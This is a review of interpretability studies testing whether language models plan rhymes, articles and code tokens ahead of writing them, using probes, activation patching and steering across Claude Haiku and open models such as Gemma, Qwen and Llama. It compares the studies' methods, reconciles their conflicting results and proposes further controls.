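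When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" features at the newline, the line became "His hunger was a powerful habit". The earlier words in the line also changed to fit the new ending. When they injected a feature for "green", which doesn't rhyme with "grab it", Haiku could still end the line on "green". In a sample of 25 poems, the line ended on the injected word 70% of the time. The injection worked only at the newline.

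*What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) objects that this evidence consists of a few persuasive examples from one closed model, which nobody outside the company can check. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026) notes that the original researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. In the other half, Haiku may have improvised, or the transcoder may have lacked the right features.

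### Reading the rhyme from the line break

Ma and Rui looked for the same behaviour in 14 open models, using methods that need less compute. They had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write 1,200 couplets, removed the second lines, and had each model write its own by greedy decoding. After "She felt a sudden sense of fright", a model might write "and hoped that dawn would end the night". They then trained linear probes to predict the rhyme word, here "night", from the model's state at one position and layer.

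The probes did much better at "fright" and at the newline than at the words of the second line, although those words are closer to the rhyme. On ordinary text, accuracy simply fell with distance from the predicted word.

The result at "fright" is easy to explain without lookahead, since the last word of the first line is enough to guess the sound of the rhyme and often the rhyming word itself. Ma and Rui didn't compare their probes with a predictor given only the first line's last word. The newline is more informative because it is nearly the same token in every couplet, so anything its state contains about the rhyme must have come through attention to earlier words.

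For each model they also measured how much the newline probe outperformed the probe at the first word of the second line, and took the largest gap at any layer. In Gemma-3 this gap grew from 0.11 at 1 billion parameters to 0.38 at 27 billion. In the Qwen3 and Llama-3 models with up to 8 billion parameters, it was indistinguishable from zero, but the largest model in each family had a clear gap. Taking the largest gap slightly favours bigger models because they have more layers, but that could hardly produce a gap of 0.38.

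### Swapping the rhyme

For the patching test, Ma and Rui used five pairs of first lines that differ only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear". They ran the "fright" version, replaced one state with the state from the "fear" version, and drew 20 completions per pair. A successful patch produced "and hoped that someone would appear".

In Gemma-3-27B, patching the last word worked in the early layers and largely stopped working around layer 30. Patching the newline began to work at about the same depth. It worked best at layer 33, where 63% of the completions rhymed with the substituted word (95% interval 48% to 78%). The interval is wide because there were only five pairs, with rates that ranged from 40% to 90%. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, patching the newline had almost no effect at any layer, and patching the last word worked throughout.

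Ma and Rui also replaced the states at one position in all layers at once. The table gives the percentage of completions that took the substituted rhyme:

| Model | Last word replaced | Newline replaced |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75 | 2 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85 | 67 |

Two controls on the last-word patches suggest that the substituted word, not general damage, changed the rhyme. Replacing the state with zeros, or with a state from a sentence about the weather, almost never produced the other rhyme. Steering showed the same pattern as patching. At the newline, it reached 85% to 95% in the middle layers of Gemma-3-27B and stayed at noise level in the other two large models.

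Ma and Rui then traced how the rhyme reaches the newline in Gemma-3-27B. Three attention heads at the newline attend almost entirely to the last word, with weights of 0.95 to 0.99. Replacing the output of any single head had no measurable effect, but replacing the outputs of the five heads that attend most to the last word shifted 46% of the rhymes. In a stricter version, where the substituted word could influence the newline only through those five heads, 57% of the rhymes shifted, about 90% of the effect of replacing the newline's whole state. Random sets of heads had no effect.

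The experiment tests the rhyme but provides little evidence about the words before it. The prompts Ma and Rui print already include the start of the second line, such as "and hoped that", so the patch could not change those words.

### Copies that nobody reads

Ma and Rui suggest that passive copying could explain the probe results in the other models. Attention at the newline may gather information from the preceding word even if no later computation uses it. The newline state would then contain the sound of "fright", and a probe could learn which words usually rhyme with it. The model could still rhyme without a plan by attending to "fright" when it reached the end of the next line.

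The patching results fit this explanation well but don't prove it. When Ma and Rui replaced the newline state in Qwen3-32B, every later position could still read the original last word. If the model reads both places and gives priority to the last word, the patch will fail even though the newline state is useful. The five heads are a reason for caution, since each looked irrelevant when patched alone.

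Blocking attention is a better test of this possibility. Maar and colleagues stopped later tokens in Gemma3 27B from attending to the last word, the newline or both. The model still planned well when they blocked either one and failed only when they blocked both. So its later layers normally rely more on the newline, but the last word can replace it. The same test on Qwen3-32B would show whether its newline state can support a rhyme when attention to the last word is blocked. If it can't, passive copying becomes the most likely explanation of the probe signal.

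A second check would test whether the copying is specific to rhyme. Researchers could put the same line in a prose passage, where no rhyme is expected, and retrain the probe at the newline. They could also probe the newline for facts about "fright" that don't matter for rhyming, such as its first letter. If the newline state encodes those just as clearly, it probably holds a general record of the last word. Ordinary text from the Pile can't serve as this control because its lines seldom end in a word that determines a later one.

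### Steering 23 models

Maar and colleagues reached a much broader conclusion than Ma and Rui. They tested 23 open models from the Gemma, Qwen and Llama families, with 1 to 32 billion parameters, and call implicit planning "a universal mechanism". Their method is simple enough to repeat on any open model:

1. Collect 85 first lines that end in one rhyme family, such as words that rhyme with "light", and 85 that end in another, such as words that rhyme with "sing".
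2. Average the model's hidden states at one position, either the last word or the newline, over each group.
3. Multiply the difference between the averages by 1.5.
4. Add the result to the state at that position while the model reads a new line, then let it write the second line.

In symbols, the state h becomes

h + 1.5 × (mean of the "light" lines − mean of the "sing" lines)

They did this for 20 pairings of ten rhyme families and sampled 1,000 second lines for each pairing. For each model and pairing, they kept the layer and position where steering worked best. All but two models then wrote the new rhyme about as often as they normally wrote the correct one. Those two were base models that seldom rhymed well even without steering.

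Steering at the last word worked in every model, but steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B. The Gemma3 27B result agrees with Ma and Rui, who did not test Gemma2 9B.

Steering also changed the words before the rhyme. After the line "Whispers of freedom found in a bird's wing", Gemma2 9B wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "light", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

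### Do the words lead up to the rhyme?

A line can change without its words having been chosen to lead to its ending, so Maar and colleagues added a regeneration test. They took the second line a model had written, deleted its last word, removed the first line and asked the same model to finish the second. If the words were chosen to reach a rhyme, the model should return to that rhyme family more often than chance, even without seeing the first line. For "And stood for years, enduring every", that family includes "trick" and other words with the same sound.

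The chance estimate came from how often the other rhyme families turned up. All the models beat chance, and lines written under steering led back to the new rhyme about as often as ordinary lines led back to their own rhyme.

This is good evidence that something in the line favours the rhyme, but it doesn't show how early the model selected the ending. A line that ends "in the dark of the" would pass the test even if the model had selected "night" only three words earlier, because the rest of the stock phrase remains after the last word is removed.

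Topic may also help a model produce the rhyme. A first line that ends in "night" is probably about darkness, so the second line may mention stars, and a model given only that mention may well write "light". Chance levels based on other rhyme families don't remove this link between subject and sound. The steered lines are a stronger test because their first line belongs to the wrong rhyme family. But the steering vector can carry meaning too, since the average of many lines that end in "light", "night" or "bright" differs from the average of lines that end in "sing" or "king" in meaning as well as sound.

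Maar and colleagues looked at how the steered newline affects later words in Gemma2 9B. Two attention heads read both the last word and the newline. On four couplets, replacing only these heads' outputs with their steered versions recovered 59% to 93% of steering's effect on the next word at a point where the lines diverged. The heads attend to the end of the first line throughout the second line, but they usually affect the prediction only near the end of the second line. Much of the rhyme's influence therefore comes late, even in this model, which is one of the two where the newline matters.

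### Choosing "an" before the noun

The choice between "a" and "an" allows a cleaner test of whether a future word shapes the one before it. Maar and colleagues wrote questions whose answers are nouns such as "whale" and "elephant", and added a steering vector at the question mark. When they steered an "elephant" question towards "whale", all 23 models used "an" less and "a" more.

Hanna and Ameisen used 458 descriptions such as "Someone who handles financial records is", and found the tendency to choose "an" only in larger Qwen-3 models. The two results are compatible. Maar and colleagues kept only questions that at least two of three small models had answered correctly, and their prompt always included one example with "a" and one with "an". Hanna and Ameisen gave a single random example, which would usually have contained "a". They also measured whether the model chose the correct article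 without steering, whereas a steering vector can change how often a model writes "an" even if the model seldom chooses correctly by itself.

Hanna and Ameisen used transcoders to find features at "is" that represent the coming noun. They set these features to zero in cases where a model had been right and multiplied them by five where it had been wrong. Zeroing the features lowered the probability of the correct article and boosting them raised it, but almost only for nouns that need "an". A model can usually get "a" right by default because it is the more common article. Boosting random features didn't help.

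A less interesting explanation is that the vector for "accountant" happens to resemble the one for "an" and so directly makes "an" more likely. Boosting the noun features had a much weaker effect when all the other features were held fixed, so most of the influence runs through intermediate features that promote the article.

Another possibility is that the model stores "an accountant" as one long word. Hanna and Ameisen address this with subtraction prompts such as "There were 5 dogs but 4 left. Now there", which should continue with "is" because the answer is 1. The phrase "is 1" is much less likely to be a stored unit, yet the larger models wrote "is", and features for the number affected that choice. The small models could do the subtraction but wrote "there are 1 dog". A third task, choosing Spanish articles, gave weaker results. No model chose "la" correctly more than 60% of the time,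 and changing the noun features had little effect because few were active.

All these representations could be breadcrumbs, since they help with the next token, but that doesn't weaken the evidence that the model uses them.

### Couplets in Qwen-3

The same models showed much less planning over a whole line. Hanna and Ameisen had Qwen-3 models complete 985 couplets and traced which features led to the rhyme. In the 14-billion-parameter model, features that detect the approaching end of a line became active partway through the second line. They directed attention back to the end of the first line, which brought in features for the sound of the rhyme. The model mostly retrieved the rhyme sound late, with little preparation in advance.

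They then turned down the rhyme features at the end of the first line and turned up those from another couplet. The larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time, whereas they rhymed correctly about 60% of the time without intervention. So a state at the end of the first line causes the later rhyme, which meets the first half of the paper's definition of planning.

For the second half, they removed the last word from both the original line and the line written under the intervention, then had the model finish each while they kept steering it towards the new rhyme. It reached the new rhyme equally often from both. When they stopped steering, it finished the altered line with the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time, so the words written under the intervention did not restrict the line to the new rhyme.

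This result need not contradict the regeneration test, because the two tests differ in sensitivity. Maar and colleagues removed the first line, so even a weak preference in the remaining words could show up against a low chance level. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and the push towards a rhyme, either of which could easily overwhelm a weak preference. A model whose lines only weakly favour their endings would probably pass Maar and colleagues' test and fail Hanna and Ameisen's.

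Hanna and Ameisen did find shorter-range preparation, which they call local planning, in a small minority of couplets. In a few, a feature for "night" was active before the model wrote "in the night". Steering with such features in children's stories sometimes produced the whole phrase, more often in larger models.

Hanna and Ameisen also tested Dong and colleagues' claim that a probe can read a story's next animal from the end of the prompt. A similar probe on Llama-3 8B scored between 0.6 and 0.7, where 1 is perfect. They then swapped the final prompt states, at every layer, between prompts that had led to different animals. If those states had fixed the animal, the second story's animal should have appeared in the first. They cite the experiment as evidence that a successful probe does not prove planning.

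### Planning and improvising in code

*Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* turns the distinction into a procedure for labelling individual predictions. A feature counts as a plan for a later token if it passes two tests:

- Its direction, decoded with the model's final decoder, ranks the later token among its top candidates.
- Subtracting that direction at an earlier position changes the next token, changes at least one token in between, and removes the later token from the output.

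The paper labels the behaviour improvisation if the feature affects the later token only immediately before the model writes it. It gives no label when the later token already appears in the prompt or when the intervention turns the output into nonsense.

The paper applied this to Gemma-2-2B. Given the carrot line, the model finished the couplet with "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit", and no feature passed both tests at any earlier word. Features for "habit" mattered only at the last step. The paper concludes that the model improvised its rhyme, whereas Haiku had planned one.

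The researchers examined the first 60 programming exercises that the instruction-tuned model solved and could label 24 of them, 13 as planning and 11 as improvisation. In one exercise, the program had to sort a list by the second item of each entry, which Python indexes as 1. A feature for "1" was active before the model wrote the comma that introduces the sorting rule. When the researchers suppressed the feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and so omitted the rule.

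The base version of Gemma-2-2B solved all 11 improvisation exercises but only 7 of the 13 planning ones. In some failures it seemed to follow a different plan from the tuned model. In one case, suppressing a feature for the minus sign made it write the correct formula. The paper infers that instruction tuning refines planning rather than creating it. The base model may also have done worse on the planning exercises because they are harder.

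Some of the planning labels are doubtful. In an exercise on tetrahedral numbers, the paper traces a plan for the "2" in the formula back to the first layer, at the word "find" in the instructions. In the paper's printed prompt format, this word ends the phrase "Write a function to find", so the model has apparently not yet read which number it has to compute. Suppressing the feature did remove the formula, but not by deleting a plan made at "find".

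The criteria allow this kind of error because any intervention that changes the next token can also change the code that follows, and a particular "2" or "1" will often disappear as a result. The requirement that the feature also promote the later token should guard against this, but the paper reports that some features had only one relevant token among their top ten. It would help to suppress features of similar strength that promote tokens the program never uses, and count how often those also pass the second test.

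### Why the studies seem to disagree

Taken at face value, these studies disagree about how widespread planning is. They variously report it in every model from 1 billion parameters upwards, in only one open model, and hardly at all in Qwen-3 couplets. Most of the disagreement comes from differences in where the interventions were made and in the evidence required to count as planning.

| Study | Models | Position of the intervention | Evidence required | Result |
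|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's study | Claude 3.5 Haiku | newline | the ending and the words before it change | planning in many poems |
| Ma and Rui | 14 models, 0.6 to 70 billion parameters | newline, compared with last word | a newline patch changes the rhyme | Gemma-3-27B only |
| Maar and colleagues | 23 models, 1 to 32 billion | last word, newline or question mark | steering changes the ending, and the line leads up to it | all models |
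| Hanna and Ameisen | Qwen-3, 0.6 to 14 billion | end of the first line, or the word before the article | a representation causes the word and shapes the words before it | articles in larger models, little in couplets |
| *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models* | Gemma-2-2B | any earlier token | suppressing a feature changes the next token and removes the later one | 13 of 60 programs, not the couplet |

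Ma and Rui also found that the last word of the first line controls the rhyme in most models, but they don't count it as a plan site. Their five pairs of lines differ only in that word, so replacing its state in an early layer amounts to editing the prompt from "fright" to "fear". A model that doesn't plan ahead, and looks back at the first line only when it needs a rhyme, would respond the same way.

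The claim about models with 1 billion parameters rests mostly on steering at this position. Steering there may change what the model treats as the last word of the first line. The model would then rhyme with the new word as it would with any other, and the intermediate words would change because the first line would seem to be about something else. Only the regeneration test and the article results provide evidence beyond this, because they measure whether earlier words suit the later one.

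An intervention can also be too close to the output. Jacopin repeated the Anthropic experiment on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 1B, suppressing the natural rhyme and injecting another word at each token in turn. In one couplet, the probability of "around" rose from almost zero to 0.46, but only when the intervention was at the final token of the prompt. That prompt already contained the whole second line except the rhyme word, so "around" was the next token and the result concerns k=1. In a later note in the paper, Jacopin reports that the same intervention at the newline did nothing in either model. This agrees with Ma and Rui, who found no newline effect in small models. The paper's original description of the final token as a planning site was misleading.

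### Telling a changed plan from a changed reading

The simplest control is to have the model repeat the first line after steering at its last word. If it writes "light" where the prompt had "wing", the intervention changed its reading. If it repeats "wing" correctly and still rhymes with "light", a changed reading becomes a much less plausible explanation for the rhyme.

Varying the timing of the substitution would be a more decisive test. Suppose the first line ends in "fright" and the researcher can substitute the state of "fear". In one run, the researcher substitutes it only while the model writes the first half of the second line, then restores the original state. In another, the researcher keeps the original state for the first half and substitutes "fear" for the rest. A model that looks back at the first line only when it reaches the rhyme will rhyme with the word in place at that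 point, whereas a model that fixed its rhyme early should tend to rhyme with the word in place at the start. Neither Ma and Rui nor Maar and colleagues report such a test.

To separate meaning from sound, the researcher could replace "fright" with "light". The required rhyme stays the same, so any change in the intermediate words must come from the new word's meaning or from chance differences between samples. Comparing this change with the one caused by "fear" would show how much of the effect on the line depends on rhyme.

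The "green" experiment in Haiku rules out the simplest version of the reading explanation, in which Haiku treats "green" as the word to rhyme with. Haiku would then usually have ended the line on a word like "seen", but it often ended on "green" itself, as expected if the newline held a target for the end of the line. However, the feature also responds to the word "green" in ordinary text, so injecting it might act partly like a mention of the colour and make the word more likely anywhere in the line. Counting how often "green" appears in the middle of the line would show how much of the 70% could come from this effect.
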